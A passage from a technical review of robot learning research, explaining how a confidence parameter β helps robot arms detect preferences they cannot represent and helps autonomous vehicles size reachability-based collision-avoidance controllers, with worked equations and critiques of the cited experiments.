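A larger simulation had five robots and ten pedestrians in a 25-by-20-metre area modelled on part of the university campus in Berkeley. All the robots reached their goals within 98 seconds. Each robot took about 0.23 seconds to plan a route, and predicting one person's movement took about 0.15 seconds. Predicting ten people's movements one at a time would take about 1.5 seconds. The predictions can run in parallel, and they would probably have to, because the benefit of replanning depends on fresh predictions.

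Neither the laboratory demonstration nor the simulation compares the system with a version that keeps β fixed. The simulated pedestrians also moved away from robots and from one another, which made collisions easier to avoid. The results show that the method can run with this many robots and people, but not how much the confidence estimate contributes to safety.

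## How can a robot tell that a person wants something it cannot represent?

A drone flying around people only has to predict where they will go, but a robot arm in someone's kitchen also has to learn how they want it to do its job. People can teach the arm by guiding it through a whole task, which roboticists call a demonstration, or by pushing it while it works. In the earlier example, a person pushed the arm down to keep a cup near the table, a preference the arm could not represent.

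*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) proposed a way for the arm to detect this from a person's pushes, and Bobu and colleagues extended the method to demonstrations in 2020. Both papers interpret β as model confidence, as Fisac and colleagues did for people walking. If the person's input looks like a poor choice under every preference the arm can represent, the arm's hypothesis space is probably missing something.

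### A joint belief over preferences and β

The arm describes each possible movement by a few features. In the demonstration experiments there were three: how fast the arm moves, how far the cup is from the table, and how far it intrudes into a zone around a laptop. The arm adds up each feature along the whole trajectory ξ to get a list of totals, Φ(ξ). A preference is a list of weights θ, one for each feature, and the cost of a trajectory is the weighted sum of its totals. The Boltzmann model then gives the probability of a demonstration:

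$$P(\xi \mid \theta, \beta) = \frac{e^{-\beta\, \theta^{\top}\Phi(\xi)}}{\sum_{\tilde{\xi}} e^{-\beta\, \theta^{\top}\Phi(\tilde{\xi})}}$$

The minus sign is there because people prefer low costs. The sum should cover every possible trajectory, which is impossible to compute, so Bobu and colleagues used 1,500 sample trajectories. They acknowledge that they have no theoretical justification for how they chose the samples.

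Doubling every weight and halving β leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a value of β means little unless the size of the weights is fixed. Bobu and colleagues therefore rescale each θ to a length of one. Each weight can be 0, 0.5 or 1 before rescaling, which gives 19 distinct preferences, and they combine these with nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. The arm assigns a probability to each of the 171 combinations and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule after each demonstration.

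To test for misspecification, the arm finds the most probable β for each preference. It has reason to think that something is missing if all of these values are below a threshold ε:

$$\arg\max_{\beta}\; b(\beta \mid \theta) < \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

The size of β depends on the features and their units, so Bobu and colleagues suggest using a few simulated demonstrations to set ε. They show two demonstrations that a computer had optimised perfectly. The first kept the cup close to the table. The arm had a feature for this, and it gave the right preference a high probability and the highest β. The second kept the cup away from the person's body, for which the arm had no feature. The arm's belief spread almost evenly over all the preferences, at the lowest values of β. Since neither demonstration was clumsy, the low β in the second case came from the gap in the hypothesis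 space.

The joint belief limits the damage even without a threshold. When β is close to zero, every trajectory is about equally likely under every preference, so the demonstration barely changes the arm's belief about what the person prefers.

### Four tests with real demonstrations

For the 2020 paper, 12 people guided a seven-joint arm holding a cup of coffee from a shelf, across a laptop, to just above a table. The researchers told them which feature to prioritise and analysed the recordings afterwards. The arm's model always included the same three features.

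| Instruction | Could the arm represent it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep away from the laptop | Yes | High confidence in the right preference from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from your body | No | Low confidence in every preference |
| Keep the cup away from your body, from a different starting position | No | High confidence in the laptop preference from some demonstrations |
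| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, but right from all 12 together |

In the first test, two people came too close to the laptop. Combining all 12 demonstrations made the arm's estimate of the right preference more certain, but the most probable β was about 1, compared with 100 for a single good demonstration. Ordinary human error therefore lowered β even though the model had the right feature.

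The third test is the most worrying. From the new starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, and from these the arm inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Other demonstrations took a short path regardless of the laptop, and these produced low confidence. Confidence also stayed fairly low when the arm combined all 12 demonstrations, but a robot in a home may get only one. The high-confidence results are examples of the limit mentioned earlier, that a robot can mistake misspecification for slight noise.

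The fourth test shows the opposite error. The table feature adds up the cup's distance from the table at every point along the path, so the best possible demonstration immediately lowers the cup to just above the table and keeps it at that height. Most people lowered it gradually. The arm had the right feature, but its formula did not match what people meant by staying close to the table, so their demonstrations looked noisy. Bobu and colleagues also acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing preference from a fault in the Boltzmann model.

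### Estimating β from a single push

The arm can process demonstrations afterwards, but it has to respond to a push while the person is still there. Updating a joint belief over finely graded weights would take too long. The 2018 paper therefore estimates β first, without working out the preference.

It assumes that the person decides how the features should change and then tries to achieve this with as little effort as possible. The push u is a set of torques on the arm's joints, and its effort is the squared size, ‖u‖². The arm works out how the push would bend its planned path, and calculates the resulting feature totals, Φ_D. It then looks for u\*, the push with the least effort that would have produced the same totals:

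$$u^{*} = \arg\min_{\tilde{u}} \|\tilde{u}\|^{2} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Phi(\tilde{u}) = \Phi_D$$

Here Φ(ũ) means the feature totals of the path after a push ũ. All the pushes that satisfy the constraint have the same feature totals, and therefore the same cost under any given preference. That cost cancels out of the Boltzmann formula, leaving only the effort. After an approximation that treats the probabilities as a bell curve around u\*, the formula becomes:

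$$P(u \mid \Phi_D, \beta) \approx c\, \beta^{k/2}\, e^{-\beta\lambda\left(\|u\|^{2} - \|u^{*}\|^{2}\right)}$$

The number k is how many independent components a push has, λ is how much weight the model gives to effort, and c does not depend on β. To find the β that makes the observed push most probable, take the logarithm and set its derivative with respect to β to zero. This gives k/(2β) = λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²), and so

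$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\|u\|^{2} - \|u^{*}\|^{2}\right)}$$

The difference in brackets is the effort that did not affect the features in the arm's model. The estimate falls as this apparently wasted effort increases.

Suppose a push has only two components, down and sideways, so k is 2, and let λ be 1. The arm's only feature is closeness to the laptop, which depends on sideways movement alone. One person wants to protect the laptop and pushes the arm 1 unit sideways and, by accident, 0.5 units down. The effort is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25. A push of 1 unit straight sideways would have had the same effect on the feature with an effort of 1, so the waste is 0.25 and the estimate of β is 4.

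Another person wants the cup near the table and pushes it 3 units down and, by accident, 1 unit sideways. The effort is 10, but the least effort is still 1, so the waste is 9 and the estimate is 0.11. Both pushes moved the cup equally far from the laptop, so an arm that used only this change would learn the same thing from each.

One weakness of the formula is that it measures wasted effort in absolute terms. If the first person had pushed six times as hard in the same direction, the waste would also have been 9 and the estimate 0.11. A well-aimed but forceful push can therefore produce the same low estimate as a push meant for something the robot cannot represent.

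### How low confidence shrinks the update

The arm then converts the estimate into a probability p that its features can explain the push. It compares the estimate with those from recorded pushes for which the researchers knew whether the arm had the right feature. Before this comparison, it treats having and lacking the right feature as equally likely.

A standard learning rule changes the weights in proportion to the change in the features, ΔΦ, which is the total after the push minus the total on the planned path. Bobu and colleagues multiply this step by a factor w between 0 and 1:

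$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\, w\, \Delta\Phi$$

Here α sets the size of a full step. For a single feature, the factor is

$$w = \frac{p\, e^{-\theta' \Delta\Phi}}{p\, e^{-\theta' \Delta\Phi} + (1-p)\,\sqrt{\nu/\pi}\; e^{-\nu\, \Delta\Phi^{2}}}$$

The numerator represents the possibility that the person wanted this change. The last term in the denominator represents the possibility that the change was only a side effect, which the model treats as random noise around the planned path. A larger ν means smaller expected side effects. The new weight θ′ also appears on the right-hand side, so the arm has to solve the equation numerically.

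Suppose the arm in the example starts with a weight of 0 on closeness to the laptop, and each push lowers that feature by 1. Let α be 0.5 and ν be 1. Suppose also that the recorded pushes give p = 0.95 for a β of 4 and p = 0.05 for a β of 0.11.

| | Push meant for the laptop | Push meant for the table |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of β | 4 | 0.11 |
| Probability that the features explain it | 0.95 | 0.05 |
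| New weight with the standard rule | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| New weight with the confidence-based rule | 0.50 | 0.11 |

The arm learns almost the full amount from the first push and about a fifth as much from the second. It still doesn't learn that the person wants the cup near the table, but it learns less of a preference they never expressed.

The result depends heavily on ν. If ν were 10, a side effect of this size would seem almost impossible, and the weight after the second push would be 0.50 despite the low β. Bobu and colleagues warn that the arm stops detecting misspecification if ν is too high or too low. They set ν from recorded pushes and have no automatic method.

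### Tests with people pushing the arm

For these recordings, the researchers asked 12 people to push the arm once while it was carrying a cup. Each person tried to change the cup's height, its angle or its distance from them. The researchers calculated β as if the arm's model included different subsets of these features. The average β was significantly higher when the model included the feature the person was trying to correct (p = 0.0017). When it did not, most estimates were close to zero, but the push still changed the other features enough to cause unintended learning. This comparison of averages does not show how often the arm would misjudge a single push.

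The main user study also had 12 participants, aged 18 to 30, ten of whom had a technical background. None had used this robot before. In two tasks they corrected an arm that carried a cup too high, and in the other two they corrected the angle at which it held the cup. The arm could represent the relevant feature in only one task of each pair. Everyone tried both the standard learning rule and the confidence-based one, in random order and without knowing how either worked.

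The researchers showed participants the movement to teach, so that everyone had the same goal. They measured regret, the difference between the feature totals of this movement and those of the arm's actual movement. They also measured the length of the path the weights took during learning, since a long path suggests that the arm kept learning things and then unlearning them.

| Measure | Arm lacked the feature | Arm had the feature |
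|---|---|---|
| Regret | Lower with the confidence-based rule (p = 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) |
| Distance travelled by the weights | Shorter with the confidence-based rule (p = 0.0025) | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) |

In the survey, participants reported less unintended learning with the confidence-based rule (p = 0.0046). They did not rate it significantly better at completing the task (p = 0.348) or at understanding what they wanted (p = 0.46). This makes sense, because under either rule the arm cannot learn a preference it has no feature for. Bobu and colleagues take these null results as support for their prediction that people would find the two rules equally good when the arm had the right feature. With only 12 participants, though, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the rules are equally good.

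Both papers report this user study, so it counts only once as evidence. It supports the fairly narrow claim that estimating β reduces unintended learning in simple tasks with a few features, when the researchers already know which features are missing.

### An earlier test based on obedience

The idea that a robot might detect a missing feature predates this use of β. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) considered a robot that infers a person's values from their orders and disobeys when it estimates that another action would be better. This can help if the person sometimes gives bad orders. But a robot whose model lacks some of the features the person cares about disobeys too often, and can do worse than one that always obeys.

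Suppose a robot knows about two features and can take three actions, which score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on them. Whatever weights it gives the features, the first or the last action is at least as good as the middle one. If a person orders the middle action, no preference the robot can represent makes that action the clear best choice. The order may be a mistake, but if the person keeps giving such orders, they probably care about something other than those two features.

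Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing features. They consider a robot that adopts the preference that best explains the person's first order. They prove that this robot will follow that order if any preference it can represent makes the order the best choice, provided the size of the preference weights is limited. The robot therefore obeys every order for an initial period and checks how many it would have followed if each had been the first. If the share is well below 100%, it concludes that it is probably missing features and continues to obey.

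In simulations with no human participants and an initial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were missing.

The earlier paper by Milli and colleagues addresses the same problem as the robot-arm work, and the 2018 paper cites it on that point. However, Milli and colleagues do not use β to measure confidence. Their β also runs in the opposite direction, with 0 meaning perfectly rational, and they show that a robot using this kind of estimate takes the same actions even when its value of β is wrong.

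A robot that doubts its model also responds differently in the two cases, becoming more obedient in one and learning less from the person in the other. Both responses can make sense, because a robot can carry out an order without knowing the reason for it, but it can infer little from a push about how its arm should move for the rest of the task unless it knows what the push was for.

Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should give robots too many features rather than too few, since a robot with irrelevant features can still learn the right preference. But extra features give the robot more ways to explain input it has misunderstood, which makes a missing feature harder to detect with β.

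### Ignoring the input or asking about it

The robot still has to decide what to do when β is low. *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input* (Bobu, 2020) suggests that it could stop and ask for clarification when a misunderstanding would be serious. If it is doing a familiar job and only adjusting to someone's tastes, it could dismiss the input. The confidence-based rule is a compromise between dismissing the input and trusting it completely.

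Dismissing a push can be the wrong choice when the push matters most. In the main example of the 2018 paper, a person pushes the arm because she wants it to stay farther away from her, but the arm has no feature for distance from people. If it ignores the push, it avoids learning the wrong lesson, but it returns to its original path, close to her body, which is what she objected to.

Asking is more useful if the robot can say what it is unsure about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each feature its own β, which represents how consistently the person takes that feature into account across demonstrations. If the distance to a laptop varies widely between demonstrations, the person may not care about it, or may have been too busy keeping the cup upright. The robot cannot tell which from the demonstrations alone, so it has to ask. To choose what to ask about,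 it compares how much each feature varies in the person's demonstrations with how much it varies in two simulated sets, one that takes the feature into account and one that ignores it. If the variation is closer to that in the second set, the robot names the feature and asks for more demonstrations that take it into account.

Merker and colleagues tested the questions with 12 people and a real robot arm. They measured the change in how well the arm's learned preferences performed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Performance rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. It fell by 0.018 when the robot asked for demonstrations without explanation, and by 0.016 when it first showed people what it had learned.

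The improvement came largely from how the robot used the answers. After naming a feature, it could give the new demonstrations more weight as evidence about that feature. Without this weighting, performance fell by 0.017 even when the robot had named the feature. When all three conditions used the same weighting, they no longer differed significantly. Naming the feature did not significantly reduce people's workload, and they did not clearly prefer it: five chose it, five preferred to see the robot's behaviour first, and two preferred no guidance.

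In this study, the robot always named the right feature because the researchers had chosen it in advance. The method also assumes the feature is already on the robot's list. The robot can ask about a laptop it has neglected, but not about distance to the table if it has no such feature.

### Learning the missing feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) use a low β as the signal to learn a new feature. When a person's push lowers the estimate of β below a threshold, the arm asks the person for several "feature traces". In each trace, the person moves the arm from a place where the missing feature is strong to a place where it is weak. To teach the arm to avoid a laptop, for example, the person starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it outward until they are comfortable with the distance.

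A single trace contains a lot of information, because the feature should be stronger at each point than at every later point. A trace of 20 points gives 190 such comparisons. The arm trains a small neural network φ to match them, using a formula that tolerates some mistakes by the person:

$$P(s \text{ ranks above } s') = \frac{e^{\varphi(s)}}{e^{\varphi(s)} + e^{\varphi(s')}}$$

Here s and s′ are two states of the arm. The training also encourages the feature to have similar values at the start of every trace, and similar values at the end. The arm then adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, and uses the push it could not explain to update that weight.

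The main alternative is to ask for complete demonstrations and learn a preference directly from the arm's raw position data. In experiments with a real arm and a user study in simulation, feature traces needed less human input than this alternative and produced preferences that worked better in new situations. But the process depends on the person knowing what is missing and being able to show it. A clumsy push can also lower β, and the arm may then ask someone to teach it a feature it already has.

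*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends this method by having the person teach each feature separately before the robot learns how to combine them. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) instead uses a single learner for several kinds of human input. In tests on a real robot with one or more features missing, this learner outperformed feature learning, even though feature learning received ten demonstrations of each missing feature. A simulated human supplied the input, so the tests do not show which method is easier for real people to use.

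Feature traces can also be ambiguous. Moving the arm away from a laptop may also move it away from a cup beside the laptop, and the trace does not show which object mattered. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) let the person move the objects while the arm's path stays the same. If the person moves only the laptop, the cup cannot be the reason for the correction.

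Ngui and colleagues tested this in a scene with a laptop the arm should avoid and a cup it could ignore. None of the four learning models they compared could connect the feature to the laptop when the traces moved the arm. When the traces moved the laptop instead, a model that used the arm's position relative to each object learned a feature close to the right one. The original feature-learning method could not, and the other two models learned to avoid too large an area. The researchers made all the traces themselves and have yet to study how other people would choose between moving the arm and moving the objects.

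## How can confidence set the size of a safety controller's unsafe zone?

A confidence estimate can also adjust the safety controller that overrides the nominal planner. Normally this controller takes over at the edge of a backward reachable tube that allows for everything the person could physically do. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) shrinks this tube by leaving out actions that are very unlikely under its model of a driver. If the driver stops behaving as the model predicts, the tube grows again. The paper's term "safety monitor" refers to the safety controller, not the confidence monitor that estimates β.

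### The tube as a game of pursuit

To compute the tube, engineers treat the encounter as a game in which the robot tries to avoid a collision and the person tries to cause one. The calculation starts from a function ℓ(x) of the joint state x, such as the gap between the robot and the person, which is zero or negative when they collide. The value function V then gives the smallest gap that will occur before the end of the horizon if both play as well as they can. In short time steps, it satisfies

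$$V_k(x) = \min\left\{\ell(x),\; \max_{u_R}\, \min_{u_H}\, V_{k+1}(x')\right\}$$

Here u_R and u_H are the actions of the robot and the person at step k, and x′ is the resulting state. V equals ℓ(x) at the last step, and the computer works backward from there. The outer minimum ensures that a collision still counts even if the robot and the person separate afterwards. The tube contains every starting state for which V is zero or less.

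In this formula, the person chooses an action after seeing the robot's. Bajcsy explains that the standard continuous-time version also lets the person react instantly to the robot. The calculation therefore assumes the worst about both what the person knows and what the person wants.

Suppose a robot car is following a person's car along a straight road, both at 20 metres per second. The robot can brake at up to 6 m/s² and the person at up to 8 m/s². In the worst case, the person brakes as hard as possible, and the robot's best response is to do the same. The person's car stops after 25 metres and the robot after 33.3 metres, so the gap shrinks by 8.3 metres. If the gap starts at 10 metres, the value is 1.7 metres and the robot is safe. If it starts at 5 metres, the value is −3.3 metres and the robot is inside the tube.

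The answer changes if the robot assumes that the person will brake less hard:

| Hardest braking the robot allows for | Gap it needs at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 8.3 metres |
| 7 m/s² | 4.8 metres |
| 6 m/s² or less | Any gap above zero |

A small change in the allowed actions can thus remove a large part of the tube. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes more generally that the sign of the value function shows whether the robot can avoid failure, but only under the limits and disturbances that the designers specify.

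To limit the computation, Tian and colleagues describe the two cars with only five numbers: the two coordinates of the person's car as seen from the robot, the difference between the cars' headings, and each car's speed.

### Taking over at the boundary

While the value is positive, the safety controller does not change the planner's action. When the value reaches zero, the controller replaces that action with the robot's best action in the game. In the example, the robot car follows its planner until the gap falls to 8.3 metres, and then it brakes at 6 m/s².

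This rule works with any planner because the controller doesn't need to know how the planner makes its decisions. Tian and colleagues tested the rule with a planner that always assumed the other driver would give way to the robot. They left this error in deliberately because a real planner will also have errors.

A controller that uses the full tube may interrupt manoeuvres that would have been safe. A robot car merging into a roundabout has to pass close to other cars, and the full tube covers many of the positions it needs. The controller then brakes or steers away even though the other driver is slowing down to let the robot car in.

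Some newer controllers intervene less abruptly. The controller in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) compares 129 possible control inputs and, of those that meet a safety condition, applies the one closest to the planner's choice. This can make an intervention smaller, but it does not change which human actions the tube allows for.

### A driver who leads or follows

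*Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving* (2020) had already tried to shrink the unsafe zone by predicting what the other driver would do. It sorted driving into modes, such as turning left or right, and computed a separate safety controller for each mode from a smaller set of actions. In simulations of a T-intersection and an eight-way roundabout, this largely avoided collisions and interfered less with normal driving. Tian and colleagues object that the robot uses the prediction without checking it, so a bad prediction also produces a bad safety controller.

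Tian and colleagues keep the idea of a smaller action set but add a confidence estimate and a different model of the driver. Most of the models described so far assume that people ignore the robot, but at a roundabout, a driver may slow down because the robot is merging. To account for this, they use a Stackelberg game, in which a leader chooses first and a follower makes the best reply. Unlike the game used to compute the tube, this one gives each driver their own goals, so a driver may cooperate.

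The driver can have either role. For a follower, the probability of a whole sequence of accelerations and steering movements over the next two seconds, **u**_H, depends on the robot's plan **u**_R:

$$P(\mathbf{u}_H \mid \text{follow}, \beta) \propto e^{\beta R_H(x,\, \mathbf{u}_H,\, \mathbf{u}_R)}$$

For a leader, it depends on how the robot would best respond, **u**\*_R:

$$P(\mathbf{u}_H \mid \text{lead}, \beta) \propto e^{\beta R_H(x,\, \mathbf{u}_H,\, \mathbf{u}^{*}_R(\mathbf{u}_H))}$$

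These are Boltzmann models in which R_H is the driver's total reward for keeping to the speed limit, driving smoothly, following the lane, making progress and avoiding collisions. Tian and colleagues learned the weight of each part from recorded traffic.

If the robot plans to enter the roundabout ahead of the other car, a follower will probably slow down to avoid a crash, while a leader will probably hold the same speed and expect the robot to wait. Either behaviour can fit the model well, so the robot has to infer the role together with β. It keeps a joint belief over the two roles and three values of β (0.1, 1 and 20), and updates it with Bayes' rule using the last two seconds of driving. If the driver's behaviour fits neither role, probability moves to the low values of β.

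The follower model also has a risk that simpler models do not. The robot's own plan to cut in makes the model predict a low probability that the other driver will carry on. A driver who hasn't noticed the robot will carry on anyway, and the robot then depends on β to detect the error in time.

### Discarding unlikely actions

The robot cannot consider every possible trajectory, so it generates a limited set from likely accelerations and steering. It calculates each trajectory's probability by averaging over its current belief about roles and β, and discards any with a probability of 0.001 or less. In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019) used a similar rule for people walking. They excluded unlikely actions and treated the rest as equally possible, so that the predictions would depend less on the exact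 probabilities.

Tian and colleagues then find the lowest and highest acceleration and steering rate anywhere in the remaining trajectories. The new tube accounts for the driver using any values between these limits at any time. If one remaining trajectory begins by braking at 3 m/s² and another ends by accelerating at 1 m/s², the tube covers every pattern of braking and accelerating in that range. This makes the tube somewhat larger than the trajectories require, but protects against small differences in how people drive.

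Solving the game again after every update would take too long, so the robot looks up the tube it needs in a set computed beforehand for different limits.

When confidence is low, every trajectory has almost the same probability. None should then fall below the threshold, so the robot should return to the full tube. But if there are too many trajectories, they can all fall below it. The robot keeps all of 500 equally likely trajectories, which have a probability of 0.002 each, but would discard all of 2,000, which have a probability of 0.0005 each. Bajcsy notes in her thesis that the threshold should be below one divided by the number of trajectories.

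The number of trajectories also determines how much doubt it takes to bring an action back. Suppose there are N trajectories, and hard braking is practically impossible at high β but as likely as anything else at low β. If the robot's belief in low β is b, the probability of hard braking is about b/N. The robot keeps it only if

$$b > 0.001\,N$$

With 100 trajectories, the robot has to put more than 10% of its belief on low β before it accounts for hard braking again, and with 500 it has to put more than 50%. Adding trajectories to describe driving in more detail therefore makes the safety controller slower to react to a bad model, unless designers also lower the threshold.

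Even when the robot keeps every trajectory, it recovers the full tube only if those trajectories include braking, accelerating and steering close to the physical limits, because a drop in confidence cannot restore an action that the robot never generated.

### Tests with simulated drivers

Tian and colleagues compared the full tube with the adjusted one in simulations of merging into a roundabout and changing lanes on a highway. One kind of driver followed the game almost perfectly, another followed it less reliably, and a third ignored it and drove with constant controls, as a distracted driver might. Each test had 20 interactions.

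They recorded collisions, how often the safety controller overrode the planner, and how much reward the robot earned compared with the full tube:

| Scene and driver | Overrides with the full tube | Overrides with the adjusted tube | Increase in the robot's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout, modelled | 23.3 | 4.7 | 27.75% |
| Roundabout, noisy | 29.8 | 7.3 | 18.26% |
| Roundabout, unmodelled | 42.1 | 41.7 | 0.06% |
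| Highway, modelled | 28.3 | 9.2 | 24.26% |
| Highway, noisy | 43.2 | 17.4 | 14.83% |
| Highway, unmodelled | 64.8 | 62.3 | 0.13% |

No collisions occurred with either tube. At the roundabout, the adjusted tube reduced overrides by about 80% when the driver followed the model and by 1% when the driver did not. This difference is intended, since the controller should give the robot more freedom only when the model works.

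The unit of the override figures is unclear. The paper defines them as an average number of time steps but describes the improvement at the roundabout as about 20%. That would make sense if the figures were percentages of time steps, because 23.3 and 4.7 differ by 18.6 points. The relative reduction is about 80% in either case.

Two further tests at the roundabout each removed one part of the method. In the test without β, the robot inferred the driver's role but always relied on the game's predictions. With the unmodelled driver, its collision rate was 25%, which would be five crashes in 20 interactions. The safety controller stepped in less often than with the full method (11.3 compared with 41.7) because the tube left out actions that the driver took. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that a smaller tube needs a confidence estimate.

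The other test kept β but used a model in which drivers ignore the robot. With a driver who followed the game, there were no collisions, but overrides stayed at 24.7, about the same as with the full tube. The simpler model could not account for the driver's reactions to the robot, so confidence stayed low even when the driver was trying to cooperate. Estimating β kept the robot safe despite the poor model, but the robot needed a better one to merge efficiently.

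The results are weaker evidence of how safe the method is in absolute terms. A controller that caused a crash in one of every ten interactions would have a 12% chance of completing 20 without one. The modelled driver is also a best case, because the simulation and the robot used the same kind of game. The distracted driver used constant controls, which gave the robot time to detect that the model did not fit. A driver who followed the model at first and then suddenly deviated from it would be a harder test.

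### Replaying real traffic

Tian and colleagues also took 200 interactions between pairs of cars from a set of traffic recordings. In each one, they treated one car as the robot and computed both tubes as the recorded movements played back. They counted a violation if the cars entered a tube, and then stopped the replay for that tube.

For comparison, they used hindsight to compute a third tube, which allowed only for the range of accelerations and steering movements that the other driver actually used in the next two seconds. No real robot could know this range in advance, but it gives the smallest tube that their method could justify. They measured how much more area the full and adjusted tubes covered than this one.

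The adjusted tube was much closer in size to the hindsight tube than the full tube was. Recorded drivers violated it less often than the full tube, though they still did so in some interactions. Even the hindsight tube was more cautious than real drivers, which Tian and colleagues attribute to how they set the limits and to the assumption that the other driver is trying to crash. Someone who knows that the other driver wants to avoid a collision can safely drive closer than this game allows.

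The replay shows that the adjusted tube would interfere less with ordinary driving, but not how many collisions it would prevent, because the recorded cars could not respond to the safety controller and the replay ended once a tube flagged an interaction. The reward weights came from the same collection of recordings, so the replay did not test the tube on unfamiliar traffic.

Tian and colleagues note that the adjusted tube was larger than the hindsight tube on average, and conclude that it preserved the quality of the safety controller. But a tube that is larger on average can still be too small in some encounters, and one with a larger total area can still miss a dangerous position. A stronger check would be to count how often the driver's actual actions fell outside the limits the robot had chosen.

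### Confidence in a neural predictor

The Boltzmann model needs a formula for what the driver values, but many self-driving systems use a neural network trained on recorded traffic. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) adapts the confidence estimate to such a network. It uses Trajectron++, which takes in the road layout and the recent movements of nearby cars and predicts a normal distribution over a driver's future accelerations and steering rates.

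β now controls the width of this distribution:

$$u_H \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\mu,\; \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\Sigma\right)$$

The network supplies the mean μ and the covariance Σ, which describes how actions spread around the mean. At β = 1, the robot uses the prediction unchanged. As β falls, the mean stays the same and the spread grows. At the lowest value that Nakamura and Bansal allow, 0.03, the standard deviation is about 5.8 times as large as the network predicted.

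The robot keeps a belief over two values of β, 0.03 and 1, and updates it with Bayes' rule and the fading described earlier. It sets β to the average of the two values, weighted by the belief. Suppose the network predicts an acceleration of zero with a standard deviation of 1 m/s², and the robot starts with equal belief in both values. If the driver's acceleration is exactly zero, the belief in β = 1 rises from 0.50 to 0.85. If the driver accelerates at 3 m/s², that belief falls to about 0.07, and β becomes about 0.10.

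A normal distribution gives every action some probability, so the robot has to limit the range of actions it considers. For each control, Nakamura and Bansal keep a range around the mean that contains 7.5% of the probability. They chose this figure because it gave tubes similar to those Trajectron++'s designers had obtained by random sampling.

This range is very narrow. At full confidence, it covers accelerations within 0.09 standard deviations of the network's mean. At the lowest confidence, it covers only those within 0.54 of the network's original standard deviations, or about 41% of the original distribution. In the example, the driver's acceleration of 3 m/s² makes confidence fall sharply, but a tube around the same mean would still exclude that acceleration if the driver repeated it. To include it, β would have to fall to about 0.001.

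The method can still produce a large tube because the driver may hold the most extreme allowed action for the whole three-second horizon, so small differences in acceleration add up to larger differences in position. The network will usually also revise its mean when the driver accelerates. But in this design, low confidence widens the prediction without expanding it to everything the driver could do.

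### Looking up the tube

Nakamura and Bansal use a forward reachable tube instead of a backward one. Confidence can take any value between the two limits, and the network's predictions change constantly, so a small set of precomputed tubes would seldom contain a close match. Computing a new tube for each change would be too slow.

They solve this by treating the limits on the driver's actions as extra state variables that stay constant during the calculation. A single value function can then describe the tubes for a whole range of limits. To keep the problem manageable, they include only the limits at the start and end of the horizon and assume that the limits change steadily in between.

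The resulting problem has 14 dimensions, while grid methods usually work only up to about six. Nakamura and Bansal therefore use DeepReach, which trains a neural network to satisfy the equation that defines the value function. After training, checking for a possible collision takes 0.0037 seconds on average. They could use the same network for both test scenes because the limits are part of its input.

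Later work applies the idea to backward tubes. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* presents a learned tube with a 12-second horizon for driving on a range of tracks. The safety controller looks up the tube for the current state and context.

### Two near-certain crashes

Nakamura and Bansal searched a public set of 1,000 recorded traffic scenes for unusual situations that Trajectron++ was likely to predict badly, and chose two. In each, a simulated robot car approached an intersection at 21 metres per second. Its planner kept the speed constant unless the robot car's path over the next three seconds crossed the other car's tube, enlarged by a collision radius of 1.5 metres. If it did, the robot car braked to stop before the intersection, or braked as hard as possible if it could no longer stop in time.

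In the first scene, a driver started from rest in the rightmost lane and made a U-turn. Trajectron++ predicted that the car would stay still or move slowly, so confidence fell as soon as the car turned. Confidence recovered later in the turn, when the predictions improved.

| U-turn | With the confidence estimate | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the stop line when the robot detected danger | 52.46 metres | 10.49 metres |
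| Braking | 4.2 m/s² for 4.9 seconds | 10 m/s² for 2.1 seconds |
| Outcome | Stopped before the intersection | Stopped inside it and collided |

The extra 42 metres gave the robot about two more seconds to react. Confidence could fall after the driver did something unusual, as long as the robot was still far enough away to stop.

In the other scene, a driver went past a stop sign too early while the surrounding cars waited. Trajectron++ takes neighbouring cars into account, so it had predicted that this one would wait too. With the confidence estimate, the robot detected danger 47.8 metres before the stop line and stopped by braking at 4.61 m/s². Without the estimate, it detected danger only 5.83 metres before the line, and the cars collided. One figure caption gives 37.3 metres instead of 47.8, but only the longer distance matches the reported braking.

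In these two scenes, the same network led to a crash or a safe stop depending on whether the robot checked its predictions. Nakamura and Bansal chose scenes where they expected the predictor to fail, so the results don't show how often this would happen in ordinary traffic. Two scenes are also too few to show how often the robot would brake unnecessarily.

They set the lower limit on β by hand, choosing 0.03 because it gave safe behaviour in these two scenes without too much caution. The scenes therefore illustrate the method but don't independently test the setting. In the U-turn, confidence fell equally sharply with every limit they tried, but it recovered more slowly when the limit was higher, because a higher limit makes the two distributions more alike. Each well-predicted action is then weaker evidence that the original prediction is right.

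### What the tubes guarantee

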